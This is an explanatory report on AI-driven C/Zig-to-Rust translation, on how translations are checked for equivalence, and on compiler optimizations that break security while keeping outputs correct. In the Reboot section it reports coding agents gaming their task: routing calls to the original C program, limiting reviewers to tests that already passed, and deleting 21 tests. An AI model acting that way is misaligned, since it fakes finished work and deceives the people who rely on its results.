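The case for merging a million lines that no person had fully reviewed was that the test suite would catch any errors. Kelley's best argument against this is that the same suite had failed to catch the many bugs in the Zig version, which were the reason for the port, so there was little reason to expect it to protect the new code.

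Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the Zig and checked that the reviewing agents were finding real discrepancies. He could not have read all of it, since a million lines in 11 days is more than one line per second, day and night. Kelley is right that the test suite didn't catch everything, as the 19 regressions show.

The argument is weaker for the memory errors that motivated the port. The tests often missed them because they appear only under unusual timing, but Rust's compiler checks for most of them without running the program, and the old code had no such check. Only the tests and the reviewers could catch an error like the vanished assertion, because both versions of that line are valid Rust.

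How much the compiler helps depends on the unsafe code. In July, Sumner counted about 13,000 uses of "unsafe", covering some 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Most are a single line, such as a call to a C library, but unsafe code can cause problems outside its own block. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes an issue, filed within days of the merge, about a function for handling file paths. The function discarded Rust's record of how long the underlying memory stays valid, so code that looked entirely safe could end up with a reference to memory that no longer existed. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe, which warns the programmers who call it but doesn't make their code correct.

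Faithful translation contributes to this problem, because a pattern that is legal under Zig's memory rules can be undefined behavior in Rust. *SWE Refactor Bench* penalizes ports that stay this close to the original. Claude Opus 5 translated one C program into Rust and passed all 4,184 behavior checks, but scored zero because the result was the same C design written in unsafe Rust. Such a port satisfies the hard constraint but achieves little of the secondary goal. Bun's port did better, since the compiler can check most of its code.

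Kelley also argues that the team could have fixed its bugs in Zig by spending more time on them, as the developers of the database TigerBeetle do. Piirainen, a long-time user, similarly suggests in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the same AI effort could have gone into careful Zig code. Nobody tried this, so the two approaches can't be compared. Sumner's account, published before either essay, mentions one earlier attempt to fix memory leaks in Zig. The team didn't merge it because, without automatic cleanup, it was hard to be confident that the fix was right.

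Some of the advertised improvements are weak evidence about the port. Sumner credits a 2–5% speed gain to optimizing across the boundary between Rust and C++ code, but Kelley points out that Zig has long supported this too. Bun also became smaller on Linux and Windows, partly because of separate work on the libraries it includes. On macOS, the final release was about 1 MB larger than the last Zig version.

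### What the 11 days and $165,000 leave out

The 11 days ended when the tests passed and Sumner merged the code, and the stable release came 98 days later. Piirainen, writing shortly before that release, lists several release dates that the team announced and missed, beginning with July 7. At the time, Bun had more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes waiting for a decision). In the previous month, the project's bot had made 15,800 commits and Sumner 790. Piirainen also quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes now come from "Claude prompting Claude". It is reasonable to worry about the years ahead, because the Rust code will be easy to maintain only if people still understand it.

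The $165,000 covers the computing up to the merge, at the prices Anthropic charges its customers. It leaves out the later security reviews, the cleanup and the salaries of the people involved. A commenter in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a forum thread about Kelley's essay, objects that a traditional rewrite would have produced well-organized Rust by the time of the merge, whereas Bun still has to pay to organize its code.

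Even so, the port was cheap if the alternative was paying three engineers for a year. Gergely quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who calls the price an incredible deal. Gergely adds that repeating it would take an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing the outcome. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port, arguing that Sumner followed a careful procedure and didn't just ask for a rewrite and hope it worked.

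### Evidence from everyday use

Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June 17. Sumner reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked an installed copy and found the unreleased version number 1.4.0 and the names of 563 Rust source files inside it. A serious fault in the features that Claude Code uses would therefore have affected a very large number of people within days. But Claude Code is a single application and doesn't use all of Bun, so running it would never have revealed the broken hot reloading, for example.

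Prisma's experience is more independent. The company runs its customers' programs on Bun and had been struggling with two faults in the Zig version. The first showed up in a test that repeatedly read the same file from online storage. Prisma reports that on the last Zig release, memory use passed 900 MB after about 96 reads and kept growing until the system stopped the program. On an early build of the Rust version, it stayed below about 120 MB for all 4,096 reads. The second fault, which made database connections hang after a paused server resumed, also disappeared. Prisma therefore launched its service on the Rust version, but says the unsafe code still needs an audit and the translated code still needs review.

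These reports are good evidence that the port achieved its secondary goal, but weaker evidence that it preserved behavior, because Prisma was checking whether old faults were gone. Differential testing of the old version against the new one would be more direct. The Zig version was available, but Sumner describes no such comparison before the merge. The team later added fuzzing, which has run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, but Sumner doesn't mention comparing the results with the old version's.

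The team did compare its next port directly with the original. In October 2026 Bun gained a TypeScript type checker, which the team had ported from Microsoft's. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, reports that the port passes all 51,210 of the official conformance tests but says such tests "aren't enough" for a program this complex. The team therefore took 72 popular open-source projects and deliberately misconfigured them, for instance by removing the packages they depend on. It ran both checkers on each project and required every error to match in file, line, column and error code. Broken projects are useful for this because they produce hundreds of error messages to compare.

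## Translating C and C++ to Rust, from one browser component to national proposals

Bun's developers moved to Rust to reduce crashes and leaks, but the main reason to move C and C++ programs is security. Both languages let a program read or write outside the memory it has reserved, and attackers can use such errors to steal data or take over a machine. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that memory errors cause around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Rust prevents most of these errors, except in code marked "unsafe". A translation could therefore remove thousands of undiscovered vulnerabilities, provided the new program still does what the old one did.

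### A JavaScript front end compared byte for byte

Ladybird is a new web browser, written mostly in C++. In February 2026 its founder, Andreas Kling, used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to port part of its JavaScript engine, LibJS, to Rust. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) reports that the port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks instead of several months. Kling decided what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. Several different models then reviewed the code for mistakes, whereas Bun's reviewers were copies of the model that wrote its code.

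Kling ported the engine's *front end*, which prepares a script to run. Its parser turns the script's text into a *syntax tree*, which records how the parts of the script fit together. Its generator then turns the tree into *bytecode*, a list of simple instructions that the rest of the engine, still in C++, carries out.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Text of the script | a + b * c |
| Syntax tree | add(a, multiply(b, c)) |
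| Bytecode | Multiply b by c and put the result in slot 1; add a to slot 1 and put the result in slot 2 |

Kling required the Rust version to produce the same trees and bytecode as the C++ version, byte for byte. This is stricter than users need, since bytecode that used slot 3 instead of slot 1 would work just as well. To meet the requirement, the Rust code has to copy even the way the C++ code assigns slots, and Kling admits that it looks like translated C++. But the requirement makes checking very simple, because the front end's output depends only on the script. A program can run both versions and compare the bytes, with no need for a tolerance or judgment.

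Comparing bytecode also reveals more than comparing a script's output, which tests only the path the script took on that run. If both versions produce identical bytecode and the same C++ code executes it, the script will behave the same on its other paths too. When the bytecode differs, the syntax trees show whether the error is in the parser or the generator.

The port caused no regressions on the 52,898 tests of Test262, the official JavaScript conformance suite, or on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running and compared their output for every script. According to Ladybird (2026), the Rust version is now the default, but users can still switch back to C++ or run both and compare them.

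This testing covers only the scripts that somebody has tried. Real websites supply a huge variety, but few contain scripts designed to attack the parser, the case that matters most for security. A script with a syntax error produces no bytecode to compare, so the tests have to check how the engine rejects it. The comparison also doesn't measure memory use. Any bug in the C++ front end should now exist in the Rust one as well.

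### Six interpreters and the tests their translators never saw

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, gave agents more freedom. Their system, Reboot, translates *interpreters* (programs that run scripts in another language) and forbids unsafe code. Agents first strip the C program down, one feature at a time. The stripped-down version of the JavaScript interpreter mujs, for example, can do little more than print fixed text. Agents then translate this small version and restore the features one by one, running the tests at every step. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780 and needed 1 to 11 short interventions by a person.

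All six finished translations passed every test Reboot had been given. One of the researchers then spent 10 to 20 hours per program preparing new tests, partly with a coding agent, and used the original C program's output as the correct answer. Reboot's agents never saw these tests.

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Provided tests passed | Share of C lines those tests run | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
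| wren | 8,325 | 851 of 851 | 88% | 91.8% |
| awk | 6,332 | 279 of 279 | 74% | 78.8% |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 134 of 134 | 85% | 78.6% |
| mujs | 17,090 | 187 of 187 | 88% | 74.8% |
| picoc | 8,486 | 154 of 154 | 81% | 69.5% |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 83 of 83 | 81% | 61.6% |

This last column gives the paper's headline range of 62% to 92%. Altogether, the translations failed 276 of the 1,096 hidden tests, or 25%. Everyday scripts probably fail less often, because the hidden tests were meant to cover many different features and most scripts use only the common ones.

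The 100% pass rate is weak evidence of quality, because Reboot's agents kept working on each translation until it passed every provided test. Line coverage isn't a reliable guide either, since the provided tests for wren and mujs both run 88% of the lines.

Wang and colleagues also translated mujs without removing features first. Both this translation and the normal one passed all 187 provided tests, so those tests could not show which was better. The researchers then ran both on the 9,853 tests from an older edition of Test262 that the original mujs passes. The normal translation passed 84% of these, and the one made without removing features passed 36%.

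LibJS's clean record doesn't show that Kling's agents were more capable than Reboot's. Kling ported only a front end, supervised closely and kept the old structure, while Reboot's agents had to redesign code to avoid unsafe Rust. In mujs, Reboot's agents replaced the *garbage collector*, which finds and frees unused memory, with a simpler scheme that never frees objects that refer to each other in a circle. A long-running script could slowly use up memory, and a test that compares printed output wouldn't detect the leak.

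Some agents also tried to avoid the work. In a trial on pocketpy without feature removal, the agent first had its program call the original C version, which would pass any test of behavior, but another agent caught this. In a second trial, the managing agent told the reviewers to check only the tests that already passed. During the normal translation of mujs, a validation agent deleted 21 tests, and a person had to step in.

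### Why faulty translations pass

Reboot's researchers looked for errors beyond their own acceptance check, which is unusual. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 translators that use language models and found only one whose developers had tested their check on translations known to be wrong. The developers of eleven translators had released both the C and the Rust in runnable form. Hassnain ran the two versions on new inputs and found 160 defects, with some in the output of every translator. Of these defects, 93 were wrong answers or crashes on ordinary inputs.

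The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations. In 81 of those cases, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. In one example from VERT, which used a tool that can examine every input within a fixed range, the C function calculates n(2n − 1) but the Rust version calculates n².

| n | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
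| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |

VERT's tool considered only 0 and 1, where the formulas agree. A wider range alone wouldn't have fixed the check, because a setup mistake kept the program from reaching the line that compares the results. The program never reached that line in any of the 90 passes that VERT recorded with this tool.

Other errors were just as basic. A translation of "tail", a standard command that prints the end of a file, printed the last three lines when asked for the last three bytes. One project checked only whether its test program reported success on exit, and the program did so even when its tests failed.

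Hassnain also found that differential testing worked when it compared complete outputs on an input that exposed the defect. FLOURINE's fuzzer had rejected all six of FLOURINE's defective files, but the developers released them by mistake. The real number of defects is probably higher than 160, because Hassnain's own tests caught only 20% to 91% of deliberately planted bugs, depending on the translator.

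### A dollar per line

IFP wants a new nonprofit to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030 for about $100 million, or $1 per line. In a 2026 talk, *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines, or $1,000 per line. Computing costs are not the obstacle, since they were about 8 cents per line of C in Reboot's six translations.

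To check equivalence, IFP would favor libraries that already have good tests. It would build a "validation engine" that goes beyond ordinary tests and AI-assisted fuzzing, though the proposal doesn't explain how the engine would decide that two programs are equivalent. Security and Rust experts would then review the results. The budget pays for tens of employees. If 50 of them only reviewed code for five years, each would have to read about 1,800 lines every working day.

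IFP accepts that even extensive tests may not be enough. It argues that AI models could verify translations automatically because they tend to be better at judging work than at producing it. As with the models that judged refactorings, a model's judgment is less convincing when it reports no differences than when it finds one.

Microsoft's best-known target comes from a job advertisement written in December 2025 by Galen Hunt, who leads a research team there. The goal was to eliminate all of the company's C and C++ by 2030, with the slogan "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, an essay by the software researcher Arie van Deursen, reproduces the advertisement. Hunt describes software that maps a large codebase and directs AI agents to change it, but he gives no method for checking that the new code behaves like the old. At that rate,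 one engineer would be responsible for about 48,000 lines per working day and could read almost none of them, so the check would have to be automatic. Four days later, Hunt clarified that the work was a research project, that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI, and that Rust was not necessarily the final destination.

### TRACTOR's results so far

TRACTOR, short for "Translating All C to Rust", is a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Six teams began work in June 2025. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of producing code that matches a skilled Rust programmer's in quality and style. MIT Lincoln Laboratory does independent testing, which neither of the other plans provides for.

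*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory's method. A translation is correct if it gives the same output, error messages and return code as the C program on every test, and newer tests also compare the files each program changes. A translated library must work as a drop-in replacement for the C version. The teams' tools never receive the test inputs, and some of the C programs also stay secret until the evaluation. Okhravi and colleagues do not claim that a translation that passes is mathematically equivalent to the original.

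The first set of programs, Battery 01, leaves out most of what makes C hard to translate, such as memory that a program requests while running. *ORBIT* (2026) quotes the official report's results for this set: the teams passed 82.2% of cases on average, the best team passed 98.7%, and the worst passed 48.0%. Battery 02 adds the harder features.

One of the teams has published its own results for Battery 02. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) report in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* that Intel's tool with Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 73 of 80 projects well enough to pass every test, and 75 when it could retry after failed tests. They also used Claude Opus 4.6 to translate a C program of about 112,000 lines built on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. They deliberately ran no tests during the translation. The result compiled without any unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately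 and some file operations were only stubs. With eight hours of work and $6.50 of computing, a developer got a benchmark script running and one command, "git blame", producing exactly the right output on a large repository. That is very cheap, but most of the program's behavior remains unchecked.

Schesch and Ernst (2026) report in *Agentic C to Rust translation* that their system, ACTOR, passed 325 of the 338 cases in TRACTOR's benchmark. The benchmark is less varied than its size suggests, because 128 of the cases are configurations of one cryptographic program, SPHINCS+. ACTOR passed 197 of the other 210. C2Rust, an older tool that converts C by fixed rules, passed 204 of them, but about 70% of its Rust code across the whole benchmark was unsafe, compared with 50% for ACTOR.

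ACTOR passed all 128 SPHINCS+ cases, and Schesch and Ernst think the strictness of the task helped. The program's output must match to the last bit, so even a simple test fails unless the whole algorithm is right. Text-handling programs can more easily pass their tests with errors remaining. Hassnain re-tested 149 of ACTOR's translations and found 26 that had passed the benchmark's hidden tests but still behaved differently from the C. In 14 of these, the only problem was how they read numbers. For instance, C's standard functions accept a number with a leading space, but Rust's usual function rejects it.

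### Objections to translating at scale

Van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize millions of lines in months. Van Deursen worries less about Microsoft, which has good tests, than about governments and banks that might neglect their old systems while waiting for such a tool. The recommendation is that they first separate the system into components, learn what it is supposed to do, use the old code to generate tests, and make it possible to run old and new components side by side.

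Ladybird's port followed much of this advice. Its developers chose a self-contained component with tens of thousands of tests, and both versions can still run together. Wallach, who manages TRACTOR, says that many old systems lack thorough tests and that producing evidence of equivalence is "harder still" than translating the code. A team will abandon its old C code only if it finds that evidence convincing.

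AI can do part of the preparation. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries from the C code alone. The tests covered a median of 91% of the branches, cost about $13 per library on average, and were as useful to Intel's translator as tests written by experts. But none of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines.

Other critics doubt that anyone will want to maintain the translated code. In a Rust users' forum thread, *DARPA TRACTOR program*, one programmer suggests using the same AI to produce clean C, which the existing developers could maintain without learning a new language. Hong and Ryu (2025), in *Automatically Translating C to Rust*, say that automatic translators help but produce unsafe code in a style that Rust programmers wouldn't use. DARPA replies that tools for finding bugs are not enough, and that a language whose compiler rejects unsafe programs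 also prevents new errors. The laboratory also has people grade how natural the Rust code is, so a translation can't get full marks just by working correctly.

### When the old behavior is the vulnerability

Removing a memory error changes what a program does, so a translation can't be both perfectly faithful and safe. Wallach gives an example of a C program that checks a password. A slightly rewritten version looks like this:

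```c
char typed[8];
int allowed = 0;
strcpy(typed, argv[1]);
if (strcmp(typed, "s3cr8tpw") == 0) allowed = 1;
if (allowed) puts("Welcome!");
```

The third line copies the user's input into a space for eight characters without checking its length. A longer input can overwrite "allowed" with a nonzero value, which lets the user in. Wallach asked Google's Gemini for a safe Rust version and judged the result perfect.

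| Input | C program | Gemini's Rust version |
|---|---|---|
| Short wrong password | Prints nothing | Prints nothing |
| Correct password | Prints "Welcome!" | Prints "Welcome!" |
| Long wrong password | Can print "Welcome!" | Prints nothing |
| No password | Usually crashes | Prints nothing |

The two programs differ in the last two rows, and any sensible owner would prefer the Rust version. The hard part is writing a rule that allows these differences but not harmful ones.

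Okhravi and colleagues judge translations against the compiled program, on the principle that "C means what LLVM does". If the C program reliably gives a certain output when compiled with their chosen compiler, the Rust version should give the same output, even if it results from undefined behavior. For this program, the rule could require the translation to let the attacker in. In practice, they leave tests with known undefined behavior out of the automatic score and assess them informally. ACTOR is similarly strict about libraries, instructing its agent to reproduce bugs in the C code exactly.

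Hassnain uses the opposite rule, which resembles refinement and ignores any difference where the C program's behavior is undefined. This rule allows the fix, but here it would also allow a Rust program that never let anybody in. C marks the end of a piece of text with an extra byte, so even the correct eight-character password needs nine bytes and overflows the space. The C program's behavior is therefore defined only for inputs of up to seven characters, and none of them is the password.

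Gemini avoided both problems by working out what the programmer had meant. That is useful, but it gives up the main advantage of having a reference program, because someone now has to judge whether the agent understood the intention correctly. Okhravi and colleagues say it is unclear how best to handle undefined behavior, but they consider changing the program without involving a developer the most dangerous choice.

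For known vulnerabilities, people can inspect each change, because each attack is a specific input and the owner can say what should happen on it. Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs, translated it to Rust and ran the original attacks. The translation removed 14 of them. Another four now caused a crash or another failure without corrupting memory, and two, which exhaust the program's stack, remained.

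Nobody can make such a list for undiscovered errors, so the exemption has to be general. It could let the Rust version stop with an error wherever the C version would access memory out of bounds, and require exact agreement everywhere else. That rule would still allow a translation of the password program that stops when someone enters the correct password. A single test of ordinary use would catch that failure, so the exemption should never excuse a failure on inputs that people rely on.

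## Compiler optimizations that are correct and still break security

Translating a program to Rust can remove a vulnerability, but an optimization can add one even when every output stays the same. Compilers introduced vulnerabilities this way long before anyone used AI to rewrite code. The C function below reads a password, checks it and then overwrites it with zeros so that it doesn't stay in memory.

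```c
int log_in(void) {
    char password[64];
    fgets(password, sizeof password, stdin);
    int ok = check(password);
    memset(password, 0, sizeof password);
    return ok;
}
```

Nothing reads the password after the call to "memset", so a compiler can save time by deleting that call. This is called *dead store elimination*, and gcc does it by default when optimization is on. The function returns the same result as before, but the password stays in memory until something else overwrites it. An attacker who can read that memory, perhaps through a bug in another part of the program, may find the password there.

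*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D’Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) named this problem. An optimization falls into the *correctness-security gap* if it preserves what the program computes but breaks a security guarantee that the programmer wrote into the code.

### Why a proof of correctness allows it

The C and C++ standards don't define what a function leaves in ordinary memory as observable behavior, so the deletion is legal. D'Silva and colleagues cite a bug report in which a gcc developer stressed that the compiler is meant to preserve only what the C standard specifies.

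A machine-checked proof doesn't prevent the deletion either, because the proof is about an idealized machine. A function's local variables no longer exist on that machine once the function returns, so there is no password left to protect, although the bytes are still in memory on a real computer. Researchers have proved dead store elimination correct. Alive2 should accept the deletion for the same reason, and any test that compares return values will pass.

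Other standard optimizations have similar effects. Suppose a program loads a secret only if it has permission. An optimizer may load the secret first and clear it if permission is missing, which is faster when most runs have permission. The final value is right in both cases, but a program without permission now briefly holds the secret.

Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that checking whether an optimization introduced a leak is much harder than checking whether it was correct. For the removal of dead stores, a tool can check correctness in polynomial time, but checking for new leaks is undecidable in general and very hard (PSPACE-hard) even for programs with finitely many states. Instead of adding a second check after the optimization, they changed the optimization itself so that it removes a store only when it can establish that this is safe. The compiled program runs slightly slower because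 the optimization keeps some stores that it could have removed. They also showed that for several other optimizations, security follows from correctness.

Programmers can also use special erasure functions, such as Microsoft's SecureZeroMemory or `memset_explicit` in the 2023 C standard, which are meant to overwrite memory even if nothing reads it again. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues) surveys the many techniques programmers had devised for this purpose. An erasure function clears only the memory passed to it, so if the compiler has copied part of the password into a register or elsewhere on the stack, that copy remains.

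The function also helps only where developers remembered to use it, and safe code may become unsafe when the compiler changes. According to LLVM's *Clang Release Notes*, version 23.1 removes stores to C++ objects at the end of their lives more aggressively than before. A class that wipes its key when the program destroys the object could lose that protection after an upgrade, unless its developers turn the new behavior off.

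### Ten minutes to recover a Kyber key

Timing can also reveal secrets. If a program takes slightly longer when a bit of its key is 1, an attacker who measures many runs can work out the key. Cryptographers therefore write *constant-time* code, in which secrets don't affect the path through the program or the memory addresses it uses.

Kyber, now standardized as ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a key in a way that should withstand quantum computers. One of its functions turns each bit of a secret message into a number, either 0 or 1665. An "if" statement would do this, but its timing could reveal the bit. The reference code uses arithmetic instead:

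number = (−bit) AND 1665

| Bit | −bit in binary | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All zeros | 0 |
| 1 | All ones | 1665 |

The processor carries out the same steps whether the bit is 0 or 1. But under several common settings, versions 15 to 18 of the compiler Clang replaced the arithmetic with an equivalent branch that tests the bit. Every output of the compiled code was still correct, yet *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* (Purnal, 2024) reported that a simple attack program running on the same laptop recovered a complete secret key in about ten minutes.

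The Kyber team had a patch ready when Purnal published the report. In the discussion that followed, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein objected that the patch would fail if someone turned on link-time optimization, which lets the compiler optimize across files. Bernstein preferred to combine the bit with a variable that is always zero but declared volatile, so the compiler can't assume its value. Another programmer posted a version of this trick, and Bernstein pointed out that a compiler could still turn it into a branch and save one instruction. Bernstein considers hand-written assembly the most convincing protection.

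Libraries that had copied the reference code also needed fixes. OSV's *CVE-2024-36405* lists a fix for liboqs and warns against relying on compiler settings as a workaround.

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) found that compilers had introduced leaks into five of eight cryptographic libraries, including HACL*, whose source code researchers had formally verified to be free of them. They compiled the libraries with many versions of gcc and LLVM, for six kinds of processor. They then ran each algorithm eight times with different secrets and compared the paths it took and the memory addresses it used. Of 5,716 compiled programs, 7.5% had a branch that depended on a secret and 6.4% had a memory access that did. Not every such leak is exploitable, and programs compiled for the most common processors had fewer. But eight runs can miss leaks, so the true shares may be higher.

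A compiler can also undo protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use. One defense splits a secret bit b into two random-looking bits, b₀ and b₁, so that the chip never holds b itself. Combining the two with exclusive or (⊕) gives b. In *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026), gcc rearranged such code so that it calculated b₀ ⊕ b₁. An ordinary rule of logic allows this:

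(a AND b₀) ⊕ (a AND b₁) = a AND (b₀ ⊕ b₁)

The right side uses one fewer operation, but it reconstructs the secret. The researchers found the problem by inspecting the compiled program and replaced the function with assembly code.

### Telling the compiler what to protect

The easiest remedy is to turn off the optimizations responsible. In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) traced the leaks to a few of them. The one that broke Kyber puts a branch in place of a *conditional move*, an instruction that picks one of two values without branching. Turning off three kinds of optimization in each compiler removed every leak the compilers had added to the constant-time code in their tests. The average slowdown was at most 3.3% for the two libraries they timed. They warn that other optimizations could cause leaks their tests didn't reveal, and a new compiler version may bring more.

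A more lasting solution is to let programmers mark which operations must stay constant-time. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a new LLVM instruction that picks between two values and that no optimization may turn into a branch. In early tests, it preserved constant-time behavior at every optimization level. Developers of several cryptographic libraries wanted it, but LLVM's developers were less sure. Friedman (2025), in *[ConstantTime][Clang] Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, was "still generally skeptical of this approach" in a review comment. On May 22, 2026, LLVM's automated tests were still running on the proposed change to Clang, and the test written for the new feature failed. The release notes for LLVM 23.1 don't list the instruction, although the list isn't meant to be complete.

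Compilers that provably preserve constant-time behavior also exist, including an extended version of CompCert. Geimer and Maurice say that few people use them because they support fewer processors and produce slower code than gcc and LLVM. Such proofs also take a lot of work. The Rocq development for *VellSSLH* (2026), which adds protection against Spectre, added 337,040 lines of code and proofs. Spectre is an attack that exploits how processors predict which way a branch will go and execute instructions before the prediction is confirmed. Programmers mark which inputs are secret, and the compiler inserts the protection, then rejects any code it can't confirm is safe.

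### Whether language models do the same

A language model asked to simplify code could easily remove the call to "memset", which looks redundant. It could also shorten the following Python snippet, which checks whether a message carries the right authentication code. Assume that the message's code and the right one have the same length.

```python
# reference program
difference = 0
for a, b in zip(code, expected):
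    difference |= a ^ b
return difference == 0

# rewrite
return code == expected
```

The two versions always return the same answer, but the reference program compares every byte, while the rewrite can stop at the first one that differs. Its running time can therefore reveal how many leading bytes of a guess are right. An attacker who could measure this perfectly could find a 16-byte code one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 256¹⁶. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) notes that compilers sometimes make this kind of replacement too.

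Unlike a compiler, a model can tell from a comment or a function name such as "constant_time_compare" why the slow version is there. SuperCoder's results suggest that this ability isn't enough to rely on. Claude Opus 4 removed the stack canary in about a quarter of the programs, even though the canary's purpose is well known.

Most other studies measure security over repeated edits rather than equivalence-preserving rewrites. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), models revised code ten times. Prompts for efficiency led to the most severe security problems. Even with prompts for better security, only 27% of the revisions brought a net improvement, mostly in the first three rounds. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models may explain security incorrectly, so a model's assurance that its change is safe is weak evidence.

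*Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) had a model repair files that describe servers and networks for a cloud provider. Over successive repairs, a security check passed and then failed in 1,103 cases, or 231 under a stricter count. The model explicitly deleted a security setting in only 3.6% of the 1,103 cases and 8.2% of the 231. Often it added, removed or renamed whole blocks to fix an unrelated error, and the new blocks lacked the old settings. A reviewer who looked only for deleted security settings would miss many of these losses.

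Repeated editing doesn't always make code less secure. Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, had five models review their own code for security in three rounds, and the share of secure code rose from 70.74% to 79.43%. Weak cryptography was among the hardest problems to avoid. The researchers measured security with a tool that detects insecure code, and such a tool may miss the removal of a useful check.

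Ordinary tests aren't much better at this. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), models repeatedly refactored code to make it more readable, and only 1,070 of 59,489 test runs failed, some because of the researchers' setup. When a refactoring broke something, it was typically an edge case such as empty input. Security checks often exist for such inputs, and many programs have no tests for them.

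None of these studies measures whether a model's rewrite leaks secrets through timing or leftover memory. Models already optimize code where this matters. *Accelerating Post-Quantum Cryptography via LLM-Driven Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) used a model to design faster circuits for cryptographic functions, with a 1.86-times speedup in one case. The study treats constant-time behavior as a "design intent" and leaves checking it to future work. Even if a model writes constant-time source code, the compiler may break that property, so the check has to cover the compiled program.

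### When equality is too strict

The password and Kyber examples call for a stricter relation than equality of results. In other cases even plain equality forbids harmless improvements, and numbers with decimals are the most common example. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A program that adds a million numbers can run much faster if it keeps eight running totals at once, but this changes the order of the additions and probably the last digits of the result. Requiring equal results would rule out the faster version, even though it may be more accurate. Ye and colleagues accept that equality can be stricter than necessary when callers need a decimal result only to within a tolerance.

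Reordering independent operations is similar. If a program requests three web pages one after another and each takes 200 milliseconds, the total is 600 milliseconds. Requesting all three together takes about 200, but the requests may arrive in a different order. This is harmless if the pages are unrelated, but if the first request logs the user in, the other two may fail.

It is hard to know what users depend on. *Hyrum's law*, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, regardless of the documentation. In 2010, for example, a new version of Linux's standard C library made the copying function "memcpy" faster on some processors by copying from the end of the data to the beginning. The C standard leaves the result undefined if the source and destination overlap, so the change was allowed.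 But Adobe's Flash player had been using memcpy on overlapping data, and the change garbled its sound. The library's developers later gave existing programs a version that handles overlaps safely, while newly compiled programs got the fast one.

Under this law, a strict reading of "observable behavior" would forbid almost every change to a popular library. But for a function inside one company's program, an agent can find every caller and see what it uses. Ye and colleagues suggest requiring equality only at a module's boundary, so functions that outside callers can reach must stay the same, while internal ones can change freely.

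### How to choose the relation

The main options differ in what they allow and what users can lose.

| Relation | What it allows | What users can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Equality on every input | New algorithms and data structures | Erasure, constant timing |
| Equality on declared inputs | Shortcuts that work only for those inputs | Correct results on any other input |
| Error bound | Reordered or less precise arithmetic | Decisions that depend on a tiny difference |
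| Refinement | Any behavior where the old program's is undefined | Safety checks, behavior that users relied on |

Declaring which inputs are allowed is often the safest way to relax equality, because the optimized version can then match the original exactly on those inputs. If a program adds only whole numbers and every running total stays below about nine quadrillion (2⁵³), ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic makes no rounding errors, so the order of addition doesn't matter and the version with eight totals equals the original. The risk is that somebody later calls the function with other inputs. Ye and colleagues would let an agent use a specialized function without a guard only if its callers guarantee the declared property.

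Two results within a small error bound of each other can still lead to different decisions. If a bank approves a loan when a score is over 0.6, the two sums above lead to opposite decisions, although they differ by about one part in five quadrillion. Errors can also add up over a series of rewrites. If an agent makes 50 changes and each result is within 0.01 of the one before, the last version could be off by 0.5. Equality doesn't have this problem, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. A check that uses an error bound should therefore always compare the newest version with the original program.

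Refinement can remove safety checks that programmers wrote deliberately. Suppose that a C program needs four bytes for each of n items:

```c
int size = n * 4;
if (size < n) exit(1);
```

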